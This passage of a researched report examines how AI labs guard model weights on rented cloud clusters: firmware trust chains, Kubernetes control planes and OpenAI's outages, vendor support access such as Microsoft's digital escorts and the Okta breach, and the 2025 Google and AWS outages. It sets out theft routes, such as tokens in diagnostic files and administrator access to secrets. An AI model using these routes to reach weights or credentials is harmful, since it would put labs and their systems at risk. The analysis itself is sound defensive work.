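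| What the lab still has to trust | Why |
|---|---|
| The processor maker's security firmware and keys | They protect the environment's memory and sign the evidence about it |
| The server's UEFI firmware | In a scheme based on the server's TPM, it supplies the first measurements |
| The virtual machine's own firmware, often based on EDK II | It starts the software inside the protected environment |
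| The accelerator's firmware | It handles the decrypted weights |
| The lab's own build and signing systems | An intruder there could get malicious software approved |
| The key service and its list of approved versions | They decide which machines can read the weights |

The second row matters most for the EDK II flaw. If the key service relies on the server's TPM, a successful attack could obtain the key to the weights. Newer AMD and Intel processors offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor itself encrypts and measures. These are meant to remain secure even if the server's UEFI firmware is compromised, so the same attack should gain much less. But Binarly warned that code running at an even earlier stage of startup could expose secrets from virtual machines and bypass the protections of confidential computing.

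Firmware can also report its own state wrongly. CERT/CC describes UEFI firmware that reported a memory protection as active when it had never been set up properly. This protection controls which attached devices can read the server's memory. Without it, someone with physical access could connect a malicious device and read data before the operating system's defences started. Accelerators are attached devices too, so a scheme that relies on the main processor to supervise them would be exposed to this kind of fault.

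Finally, a lab has to decide what to do when firmware it has approved turns out to be flawed. If it had accepted only repaired firmware on the day TianoCore published its advisory, it would have shut out every affected server whose maker had not yet released an update, perhaps stopping its work for months. Continuing to accept the old version would have exposed the keys to an attacker who could exploit the flaw. The lab could instead keep the old version on its list for a limited time and refuse keys to servers that had started over the network, if the evidence reliably showed how a server had started. Once the provider installed the update, the lab could remove the old version from its list without waiting for the provider to raise the minimum version in the servers' fuses.

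## Cluster orchestration: who runs the scheduler, and what OpenAI's outages showed

Attestation can show that a server started with approved firmware and software, but an orchestrator then determines which programs the server runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Kubernetes, an open-source orchestrator that began at Google. Kubernetes has a control plane separate from the cloud provider's. It manages servers in groups that are also called clusters, so a lab's dedicated cluster may contain many Kubernetes clusters.

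A lab can run the Kubernetes control plane itself or have its provider run it. OpenAI appears to have run its own in December 2024, when a faulty change to its monitoring took ChatGPT down for hours.

### How Kubernetes starts a job

Suppose a researcher wants to run a training program on 2,000 servers, which Kubernetes calls nodes.

1. She sends a description of the job to the API server. It lists the container image (the program packaged with everything it needs), the number of copies to run and the secrets each copy requires, such as a password for the storage system. The API server checks who she is and what she may do.
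2. The API server records the job in the state store, normally a database called etcd. Several machines each keep a copy of the database, and a change takes effect only after a majority of them have saved it.
3. Kubernetes creates a record for each of the 2,000 copies, which it calls pods. The scheduler chooses a node for each pod and sends its choices to the API server.
4. An agent on each node, the kubelet, learns from the API server that it has a new pod. It downloads the image, fetches the secrets and starts the program.

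Almost everything in Kubernetes goes through the API server. If it fails, running programs continue, but Kubernetes can't start new ones or replace those that crash. A large training job may not last long in that state. At the illustrative rate of 85 repairs a day on Project Rainier, a job using every server would lose one about every 17 minutes.

Programs in a cluster also have to find one another, usually through DNS, which turns a name into a network address. Kubernetes' internal DNS gets its addresses from the API server.

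### What an administrator can do

A Kubernetes administrator can cause all four harms. She can run any program on any node with full access to that node's memory, disks and accelerators, so she can read the weights of a model running there. She can replace the training program with an altered one, or delete the job. She can also see from the list of jobs which teams are running what, and on how many machines.

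Someone who controls the scheduler can read the secrets that jobs receive. An intruder with those secrets might be able to copy checkpoints straight from storage without touching the training servers again. OpenAI's AccessManager, which handled staff requests for weights, would not necessarily have prevented this, because a running job already has the access it needs.

Kubernetes can restrict most users to one part of a cluster, but somebody needs full rights to maintain the whole cluster. The people who operate the machines behind the API server may also be able to bypass the restrictions. Encrypting the secrets in the state store protects them if someone steals a copy of it, but the API server has to decrypt them before handing them out. A lab therefore has to trust whoever runs the API server about as much as its own administrators, unless the operator has built technical limits on its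 staff's access, as AWS did with Nitro.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, the lab rents machines and runs all of Kubernetes on them. OpenAI's account of the December 2024 outage suggests the company worked this way, since its own engineers added capacity to the API servers. The provider would normally do that on a managed service.

In the second arrangement, the provider runs the control plane and the lab supplies the jobs. AWS does this through Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), running the API servers and the etcd database in several data centre locations and replacing any that fail. Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's head of infrastructure, said at AWS's 2025 conference that EKS managed more than 99% of Anthropic's capacity on AWS, according to Kazuya's machine-made transcript. Rainier therefore very probably depends on EKS and on AWS's login, key and networking services.

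In the third, the provider also runs the training service on top. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* describes how the team behind Amazon's Nova models combines EKS with SageMaker HyperPod, which monitors server health and helps long training jobs recover from failures. HyperPod can itself run on EKS, so in that setup a customer depends on both services.

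| | Lab runs Kubernetes | Provider runs the control plane | Provider runs the training service |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server and state store | Lab | Provider | Provider |
| Recovery of failed jobs | Lab | Mostly the lab | Mostly the provider |
| Who might read job secrets | The lab's administrators | Also the provider's operators, unless technical limits stop them | The same, through more systems |
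| Who repairs a failed API server | Lab | Provider | Provider |
| Example | Probably OpenAI | Anthropic on AWS | Amazon's Nova team |

The lab can still run its own scheduler in the second arrangement. Anthropic schedules its large training jobs with its own program, Cartographer, and uses the standard Kubernetes scheduler for most other work. The standard scheduler places one pod at a time, which doesn't suit a job that can't start until thousands of pods are ready. Cartographer places the whole job at once and puts pods that exchange a lot of data near each other on the network. DasSarma said good placement could make a two- to threefold difference. But Anthropic still depends on EKS, because Cartographer gets its information from AWS's API server and sends its decisions back there.

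### How AWS and Google built very large clusters

The best argument for the second arrangement is that Kubernetes is hard to run at the size a frontier lab wants. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025) announced support for up to 1.6 million Trainium chips under one control plane. Rainier's roughly 31,000 servers would use less than a third of the node limit.

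AWS advises most customers to split their work among smaller clusters, so that one failure affects only part of it. *Under the hood* argues that AI training is an exception. If a lab divides its servers among several clusters, some will sit idle in one while jobs wait in another, and many training tools assume that all their machines are in the same cluster. DasSarma similarly said that Anthropic's largest training job is a single application, and that splitting it over several clusters would mean building another Kubernetes on top to coordinate them.

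The main obstacle was etcd. Each change has to wait for a majority of the database machines to save it, and a cluster of 100,000 nodes produces thousands of changes a second. AWS made three alterations:

- It moved the job of agreeing on changes and storing them safely to "journal", an internal AWS service that it has been developing for more than a decade.
- Since journal keeps a permanent log, AWS could hold the working database in memory instead of on network disks, which is much faster.
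- It put the busiest kinds of record into separate databases. This allowed up to five times as many changes a second.

Google went further and replaced etcd. In *65,000 nodes and counting*, Bradstock and Różacki (2024) announced that Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, was moving to a store based on Spanner, the company's distributed database. The new store accepts the same commands as etcd, so the rest of Kubernetes didn't have to change. In *How Google Does It*, Massri and Różacki (2025) reported an experimental cluster of 130,000 nodes, a size Google did not yet officially support. Each node sent an update every ten seconds to show that it was still working. These updates alone came to 13,000 a second, and Google saw no sign that the store was near its limit.

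| | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supported cluster when announced | 100,000 nodes (July 2025) | 65,000 nodes (November 2024) |
| Largest experiment | 100,000 nodes | 130,000 nodes (November 2025) |
| State store | Altered etcd | New store with etcd's interface |
| Internal service it relies on | Journal | Spanner |
| Pods scheduled per second in tests | Up to 500 | Up to 1,000 |

The companies ran these tests themselves, but they describe them in enough detail to be credible, and large customers already use the services. Google had "numerous" customers with clusters of 20,000 to 65,000 nodes in late 2025. AWS reports that the share of Anthropic's write requests finishing within 15 milliseconds rose from 35% to more than 90%. By the time of DasSarma's talk, Anthropic had used the enlarged clusters for about six months. Its head of compute, James Bradbury, also welcomed Google's 65,000-node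 clusters, but his comment doesn't show how much of Anthropic's work runs on them.

The new designs also change what customers share. In standard EKS, each Kubernetes cluster has its own three etcd machines, so a failed database stops only that cluster. Spanner supports many other Google services, and journal probably serves more than one EKS customer. A fault in either could stop several customers' control planes at once. This risk is realistic: in 2025, Google Cloud had a worldwide outage, and a failure centred on one AWS region affected many customers. The store also holds job secrets, so a lab should ask whether they are encrypted before they reach the internal service, and who holds the key.

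Mistakes can also spread quickly through a large cluster. In AWS's test, replacing the operating system image on all 100,000 nodes took about four hours. That speed helps with urgent security fixes, but an administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, could install a bad image just as fast. Kubernetes lets operators limit how many nodes change at once, though a full administrator can raise the limit.

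### The outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains how a change meant to improve reliability disabled most of the company's large Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI had hundreds of clusters around the world and built a telemetry service to collect better data on their control planes.

The service made every node send demanding requests to its cluster's API servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request was proportional to the number of nodes, the total load was proportional to the square of that number, so a cluster 100 times as large would have faced 10,000 times the load. OpenAI had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the problem appeared only above a certain cluster size. Before the release, OpenAI had checked how much processing power and memory the service would use,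 but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

The release reached all the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. The API servers in most of the large clusters became overloaded, and DNS could no longer get up-to-date addresses from them. Programs kept working for a while because each node had cached recent DNS answers. Those answers expired over the next 20 minutes, and by then the release had gone almost everywhere. With the caches empty, the nodes sent many more DNS requests, which increased the load on the control plane.

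Alerts went off at 3:13, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16. The fix was to remove the telemetry service, but they had to do that through the API servers, which were too busy to respond. The engineers simultaneously shrank some clusters, blocked access to the administrative interfaces and added capacity to the API servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they had found the cause. As programs restarted, they tried to download files at once and overloaded other systems. The last cluster recovered at 7:38.

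ChatGPT, the video service Sora and the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models all failed or became unreliable. OpenAI did not say whether training runs stopped too. It ruled out a security incident and did not blame a cloud provider.

The control plane failure spread to OpenAI's products through DNS. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, wrote that a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe if OpenAI's clusters resembled those of his employer, Render, a hosting company that also runs its own Kubernetes. OpenAI promised to reduce dependence on the control plane, release changes more gradually and test whether its services could run longer without it. It also planned an emergency way to reach the API servers.

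### The update of June 2025

Six months later, OpenAI had another long outage, this time with a fault on the nodes. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, many of its rented GPU servers began to lose their network connections. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. Engineers reinstalled the affected machines, and service fully recovered by 3 p.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after the outage began.

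OpenAI traced the fault to a daily automatic update of the host operating system. The update restarted systemd-networkd, the Linux program that manages network settings. The program conflicted with OpenAI's own networking agent, and the servers lost all their routes, which specify where to send data.

OpenAI's remedy suggests that "host operating system" meant the operating system inside its rented virtual machines, rather than the cloud provider's software underneath them. OpenAI turned off automatic updates on these machines, which it calls "GPU VMs". On Azure, for example, the customer is responsible for the operating system inside a virtual machine.

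OpenAI did not name the company that issued the update. It was very probably Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux:

- Ubuntu's *USN-7559-1* (2025), published on 9 June, announced a security update for systemd, the software that includes systemd-networkd.
- Heroku, a hosting company, had a similar outage that began at 06:00 UTC on 10 June, 36 minutes before OpenAI's. Heroku (2025) also found that an automatic update had restarted its networking software and removed routes. Orosz (2025), in *Why reliability is hard at scale*, traced that to the Ubuntu update.
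- The Stack's *Why a "routine" Ubuntu update knocked ChatGPT offline* attributes OpenAI's outage to an automatic systemd update for Ubuntu.

The timing also fits, since Microsoft says that on Azure's managed Kubernetes, for example, Ubuntu nodes that update themselves do so at around 06:00 UTC. Most likely, then, Canonical published the update and an automatic updater inside OpenAI's own virtual machines installed it. Nothing suggests that the cloud provider sent it. The updater may have been on by default in the operating system image, but OpenAI could have turned it off, as it did afterwards.

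Renting from several clouds does not remove this kind of dependence. Orosz recalls that the monitoring company Datadog went down in 2023 after an almost identical Ubuntu update, even though it used five regions and three cloud providers. All of them ran the same operating system and updated at nearly the same time.

### What a lab takes on when it runs Kubernetes

A lab that runs its own Kubernetes keeps the provider's Kubernetes operators away from its job secrets, and a fault in EKS or GKE can't stop its scheduler. But the provider still controls the servers and can delete them or install firmware on them, so the lab is only partly protected against theft. The lab also has to design, test and repair a system that few organisations run at this size.

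A provider probably helps most with testing. OpenAI's test cluster was too small to reveal the December fault, and few labs want to set aside tens of thousands of servers for tests. AWS says it continually tests EKS with 100,000 nodes. Customers could still overload a managed API server with their own telemetry, and DasSarma said that Anthropic has to protect the control plane from runaway programs. But the provider can usually reach the API servers from its own side, so its engineers are less likely to be locked out when the servers need repair.

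A managed control plane would not necessarily have prevented the June outage, because the customer often still chooses the nodes' operating system. Orosz quotes an engineer who reported that the same Ubuntu update broke Kubernetes nodes using AWS's networking software. Azure's managed Kubernetes offers more protection if the customer accepts it. Microsoft's *Azure Kubernetes Service patch and upgrade guidance* describes how Microsoft tests Ubuntu's daily security fixes and packages them for customers. Microsoft notes elsewhere that every setting except "unmanaged" turns off Ubuntu's own updater. The lab then depends on Microsoft to choose and deliver security fixes.

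Turning off automatic updates also creates a security risk. The June update fixed a flaw that could leak sensitive information when a program crashed, and a lab that installs such fixes by hand leaves its servers exposed until it installs them. Testing each update on a small group of GPU servers first would probably have caught the networking fault within hours, with a short delay for the other servers.

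Emergency access involves a similar compromise. OpenAI's outages lasted longer because in December 2024 it had no reliable way to reach an overloaded API server, and in June 2025 it lacked a tool for quickly reconnecting servers that had lost their network connection. But RAND lists emergency access among the less secure routes a thief could use. A lab that builds it needs to guard it as carefully as its administrators' accounts and make sure it still works when the ordinary login service is down.

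## Support access: Microsoft's digital escorts and the Okta support breach

The provider's staff also need access to a cluster when something breaks. The illustrative rate for Project Rainier is about 85 repairs a day, and a lab could hardly supervise each one.

Support access takes four main forms:

- In a remote session, an engineer logs in to a server, or to the software that manages it, and enters commands.
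- With a diagnostic file, the customer or the server sends logs, settings or a copy of memory to the support team.
- An emergency account has broad rights and stays unused until the normal login fails.
- For hands-on work, a technician goes into the data hall to replace parts or attach test equipment.

### How digital escorts worked

From about 2016 to July 2025, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems by telling American workers what to type. These workers, called "digital escorts", had security clearances. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025), published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, revealed the arrangement.

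The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers in India, China and the European Union. Its officials suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the government cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who discussed the rules with the government, said that would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and he called escorting "the path of least resistance".

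For each repair, the engineer met an escort in an online chat, briefly described the task (updating a firewall, for example, or searching logs for a fault) and supplied the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. It advertised the escort job starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a security clearance, but technical skills were optional.

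The data involved was the government's most sensitive below the classified level. According to ProPublica, it included material that directly supports military operations.

### What the escorts could check

Only the escort had access to the system, so the arrangement met the letter of the citizenship rule and Microsoft could say that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, similarly said that the engineers only advised authorised administrators. But whoever writes all the commands largely controls what the system does, even if someone else enters them. US government guidance on maintenance in restricted offices already said that escorts should be technically qualified, but many digital escorts apparently weren't.

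An escort could stop an engineer from seeing passwords or customer data, end a suspicious session and report it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorting provided "a recording and a witness". He acknowledged that an escort would not notice if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. One current escort thought sabotage would certainly be discovered, but perhaps only after the damage was done.

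Microsoft also had audit logs, automated code reviews and an internal review called Lockbox, though Burke and Dudley don't explain how Lockbox worked. A former Microsoft vice-president who helped develop the escort system considered the remaining risk minimal. Insight Global said it assessed applicants' technical ability and trained them. These safeguards may have caught what escorts missed, but nobody has published an independent test of them.

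Microsoft and DISA confirmed the main facts about how the system worked, so the evidence for them is strong. There is no public evidence that an engineer in China misused the system. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Storm-0558 did not mention escorts, and two former board members did not remember discussing them.

### What Microsoft had told the government

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. In a few paragraphs of the 125-page document, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would provide "escorted access" for staff who had not passed screening. Microsoft did not mention that those staff could be foreigners working abroad, or that the operator could be a staffing company's contractor.

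DISA accepted the plan. In ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*, Dudley recalls that when she asked about escorts, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew of them. Kratos, an outside assessor that Microsoft chose and paid, as the government's rules allow, had checked Microsoft's compliance. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials.

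A lab could easily make the same mistake with a support contract. If the provider promises that "authorised personnel" will supervise all access, the lab learns little unless the provider also says who employs the supervisors, where they and the engineers they supervise work, and whether the supervisors can understand the engineers' commands.

### What changed by 2026

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud three days after the report appeared. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security.

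In September 2025 the department changed its rules for cloud providers. ProPublica lists three main requirements:

- Only staff from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to.
- Logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, with their country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

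Congress put the ban into law in December. According to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, it covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Summaries of the provision, section 1692, differ on whom it excludes. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries, while ProPublica describes a ban on anyone based there. Only the first description would cover a Chinese citizen working in Seattle.

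The September rules still allow engineers from friendly countries to maintain the department's systems under escort, even though Hegseth had written, as ProPublica reported, that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain them. Microsoft declined to say whether it would keep using escorts, but it confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other public bodies.

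The law required Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026, and then every year for three years. The Pentagon has told ProPublica that it can't comment on whether its investigation found anything.

None of these rules covers a commercial AI cluster. A provider that had to use escorts for the Pentagon might let the same engineers work unescorted on a lab's servers. Amazon and Google declined to say on the record whether they use escorts for their government customers.

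### The files in Okta's support system

Support staff can also expose a customer without logging in to its systems. When a customer reports a problem, Okta, the login company, often asks for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of what a web browser sent and received. Okta (2023) said its staff use the recording to reproduce the fault.

After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, which the browser sends back with every request. A recording of those requests therefore contains the token. A thief who copies it can often use it until it expires, without a password or second login factor, as with Entra's bearer tokens.

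Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files that 134 customers had uploaded to Okta's support system. That was less than 1% of Okta's customers, according to Bradbury's *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023). Some were HAR files with live tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five companies. Dark Reading's *Okta Customer Support Breach Exposed Data on 134 Companies* names 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare as three of the five. All three sell security products, so even careful customers had uploaded files with live tokens.

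The figure of 134 includes only the customers whose files were exposed. Security Affairs' *Okta reveals additional attackers’ activities in October 2023 Breach* reports that Okta later said the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of its support system's users. That list is useful for phishing because many of those users administer their companies' logins.

The support system was separate from the service that handles customers' logins, and Okta said the intruder did not affect that service. The separation didn't protect the five companies, because they had put tokens for the login service into the less protected support system.

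Customers traced the intrusion before Okta announced it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says Cloudflare discovered an attack on 18 October and linked it to a token in a recent support ticket. 1Password had also found an attack, but after Okta assured it that Okta had not been breached, 1Password focused its investigation on the employee who had uploaded the file.

Diagnostic files from an AI cluster can contain similar secrets. An error log may include the password a job uses to reach the checkpoint storage, and a crash dump copies whatever was in memory. Each Trainium2 chip has about 103 gigabytes of memory, so a full dump of one chip could contain a tenth of a one-terabyte model. A lab can block files of that size, but a storage password is only a few bytes and might give access to every checkpoint. So the lab has to remove credentials from a file before sending it, and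 cancel any that were in use while the file was being recorded, in case it missed one.

### Approval by the customer, and the exceptions

Microsoft and Google let customers approve or refuse some requests for support access. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see a customer's data to fix a fault has to request access and give a reason. If the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited time, and Azure logs the request and the decision. Google's Access Approval works similarly. AWS relies instead on its claim that no operator can reach customer content on Nitro servers, which, if true, would mean customers have no such requests to approve.

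Microsoft's documentation for Customer Lockbox lists three situations in which it doesn't ask the customer:

- An emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident, requires urgent action to restore a service or prevent the loss of data.
- An engineer working on Azure itself sees customer data by accident, for example while recording traffic on a network device.
- A government or court makes a legal demand for the data.

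Google makes broadly similar exceptions for legal demands and urgent work on outages.

The emergency exception is reasonable, because without it an outage could last all night if the approver is asleep. But it also leaves a lab with the least control when its cluster is failing, which is when the most engineers are likely to be looking at it. An intruder inside the provider could try to pass off a theft as urgent repair work.

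The exception for accidents assumes that an engineer will see little data, but that may be wrong on an AI cluster. One InfiniBand link in OpenAI's GB300 cluster can carry 100 gigabytes a second, so even a short recording could include many pieces of the weights if the lab hasn't encrypted its traffic.

Approval also shares a weakness with escorting. The lab's approver sees the stated reason for the access, but not what the engineer will do once inside. A lab would learn more from a log of every command, like the one the Defense Department now requires, if it received its own copy and had someone who could understand it.

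### Which repairs can expose the weights

Most repairs on a dedicated cluster don't require anyone to look at running memory. The orchestrator can move the job elsewhere and shut the server down before the technician starts work. The table is an inference from how such servers work.

| Repair | Needs access to running memory? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a fan or power supply | No | Someone is physically close to the server |
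| Replacing an accelerator or memory module | No, if the server is off | The new part could contain altered firmware |
| Replacing a disk | No | The old disk may hold readable checkpoints or passwords |
| Replacing a cable or switch | No | Someone could copy unencrypted traffic |
| Reinstalling firmware | No | A bad version could affect later jobs |
| Investigating a crash | Sometimes | A memory dump may contain weights or passwords |
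| Finding a fault that appears only while a job runs | Often | An engineer may see the job's memory or traffic |

Customer approval probably doesn't cover most of these repairs, because the technician doesn't need the customer's data. For those repairs, the lab depends on encrypted disks, checks of replacement parts and the provider's rules for its data halls.

For the last two rows, the lab can often try to reproduce the fault with a test model whose weights are random numbers. The provider's engineers can then examine everything in memory without seeing anything valuable. This won't always work, since some faults appear only in a real job running on thousands of servers.

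If one in a hundred of Rainier's 85 daily repairs needed access to a live job (again only an illustration), that would be about six a week. A lab could assign its own engineer to watch each of those and understand what was happening, but it could not do so for all of the roughly 600 weekly repairs.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the support terms for its clusters. In 2024, OpenAI asked providers for protection against unauthorised cloud engineers and technicians, but it has not said whether it uses Customer Lockbox or negotiated stricter terms with Microsoft. AWS's general service terms don't specify whether contractors repair Rainier's servers or what happens to disks that technicians remove.

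## Outages that revealed hidden dependencies: Google Cloud and AWS in 2025, Microsoft in 2026

Providers can act without customer approval in emergencies, which are not rare. Google Cloud had a worldwide outage in June 2025, AWS had one centred on Northern Virginia in October 2025, and Microsoft 365 went down for about a day in November 2026. Each company later explained its outage in enough detail to show the dependencies among internal services that customers seldom hear of until one fails.

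A lab that rents a cluster would want to know whether the same failure could stop a training run, and whether someone who took control of the failed service could read the model weights. The providers' reports give much better evidence on the first question than on the second.

### Google Cloud: a record with blank fields

Before Google Cloud carries out an API request, such as a command to start a machine, it checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota, which is a limit on how much of a service one customer may use. The program at the centre of these checks is Service Control. It runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's repost of Google's incident report, gives the sequence:

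1. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy record appeared. None did, so the release caused no trouble.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy record with blank fields entered the database. (Google does not explain who or what added it.) The database, Spanner, copied the record to every region within seconds.
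3. In each region, Service Control read the record, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed. It restarted, read the record again and crashed again.

The new code lacked two ordinary safeguards. The first was error handling, which would have let Service Control reject a bad record and keep running. The second was a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google thinks a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

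A third weakness was that Google copied policy records to every region at once, because quotas apply worldwide, whereas it released software region by region. Running Service Control separately in each region gave no protection, since every copy received the same bad record at nearly the same time.

Google had built an emergency switch for the new check. Its engineers were investigating within 2 minutes, knew the cause within 10 and had turned the check off everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first.

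One of the largest regions, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. As the many copies of Service Control restarted there, they all read the same database table at once and overloaded it. Engineers normally prevent this by making each program wait a random time before it tries again, and longer after each failure. Service Control didn't do that, so Google's staff had to limit the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases. Some products took longer to recover, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

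Google's public status page was down too, which delayed the company's first notice by about an hour. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it along with the services it covered.

BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that existing infrastructure largely continued to serve users during the outage, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing, expanding or repairing it. A training job could probably have kept running unless something in it broke, in which case its operators would have had little ability to intervene.

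### AWS: an address with nothing behind it

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Programs find its network addresses through DNS. The addresses change constantly as AWS adds equipment and removes faulty machines, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically.

One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that two can carry on if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them interfered with each other. The plan numbers here are only for illustration:

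1. The first Enactor checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied plan 150 to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
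4. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own. Plan 100 was one of them, and deleting it emptied the DNS record that now relied on it.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes a step first. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand.

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 a.m. DynamoDB was working normally again by 2:40. EC2, which provides Project Rainier's servers, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., about 11 hours later.

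EC2 manages its physical servers, which AWS calls droplets, with a program called DropletWorkflow Manager. The program holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that the two are in contact, and must renew it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired, and EC2 doesn't place new work on a server without a lease. Customers who requested machines got insufficient-capacity errors, even though the servers were there and switched on.

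When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queue. The manager had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

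New machines could then start, but many had no working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog, which it cleared at 10:36. Before that, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, had been testing new machines whose settings hadn't arrived. When the tests failed, the load balancers took healthy equipment out of service, until engineers turned off this automatic response.

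According to AWS, machines that customers had started before the outage stayed healthy throughout.

### What failed outside Northern Virginia

Several functions in other regions depended on systems in Northern Virginia, so the outage could affect customers who had no machines there.

| Function | What happened outside Northern Virginia | Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in to AWS's web console | Errors for root users (the owners of accounts) and for some customers who log in through their own company's identity service | 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. |
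| Queries in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service | Failed in every region for users with IAM logins, because of a defect that sent a request to Northern Virginia | 11:47 p.m. to 1:20 a.m. |
| Support cases | Customers could not open, read or update them | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |

The login failures affected company logins that used AWS's general sign-in address, so a customer that had set up a regional address may have avoided them. Redshift users whose accounts existed only inside Redshift were unaffected. Few people would think about these small configuration choices before an outage.

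AWS's support system also failed, even though it moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass the service that holds account details if that service didn't respond. Instead, the service returned invalid data, and the support system locked out legitimate customers. For almost three hours, a lab having trouble with its cluster could not have opened a support case through the console or the API.

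In Northern Virginia, the outage twice disrupted the service that issues temporary credentials. It also caused launch failures and delays in EKS, on which nearly all of Anthropic's AWS capacity depends. Rainier's best-known site is in Indiana, and neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have reported an effect on training there.

### Static stability

A property that AWS calls static stability protected the running machines. A statically stable system keeps working in its existing state when something it depends on fails, without needing any changes.

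AWS's *Control planes and data planes* lists many steps in launching a machine, including finding a physical server with room, assigning network connections, preparing a disk, creating credentials and applying security rules. Any of these steps can fail, which is why AWS expects control planes to fail more often than data planes. Once the machine is running, it already has what these steps provide. AWS's *Static stability* claims that it is then as available as an ordinary physical server and needs no control-plane command to stay on or come back after a reboot.

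The October 2025 outage severely tested that claim, since EC2's control plane was impaired for 14 hours. AWS itself reported that running machines survived, but thousands of customers could have contradicted it if they hadn't. The claim about reboots is less certain. AWS says that a server without a lease needed a new one before EC2 could process further changes to the state of its machines, and that EC2 uses the lease to track reboots that customers start from inside a machine.

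AWS advises customers to start spare machines in advance rather than rely on launching them during a failure. This is easier on a dedicated cluster because the lab already pays for every server. At the illustrative rate of 85 repairs a day, a cluster of Rainier's size would lose about 50 servers in 14 hours. If the lab kept 50 spares running, less than 0.2% of its 31,000 servers, it could replace them all without making any requests to EC2.

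Spare machines don't help if the lab can't assign work to them. A training job also depends on its orchestrator, which can fail while the provider's machines are healthy, as happened at OpenAI in December 2024.

Expiring credentials are another limit. Redshift's machines hold credentials that need regular renewal. Some credentials expired during the October outage, and Redshift's automation tried to replace the affected machines. EC2 couldn't launch replacements, so the databases got stuck partway through the change and stopped answering queries. AWS finished repairing them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began. A training job that can't renew its credentials might keep running but be unable to save checkpoints. If it then crashed, it would lose all the work since its last saved checkpoint.

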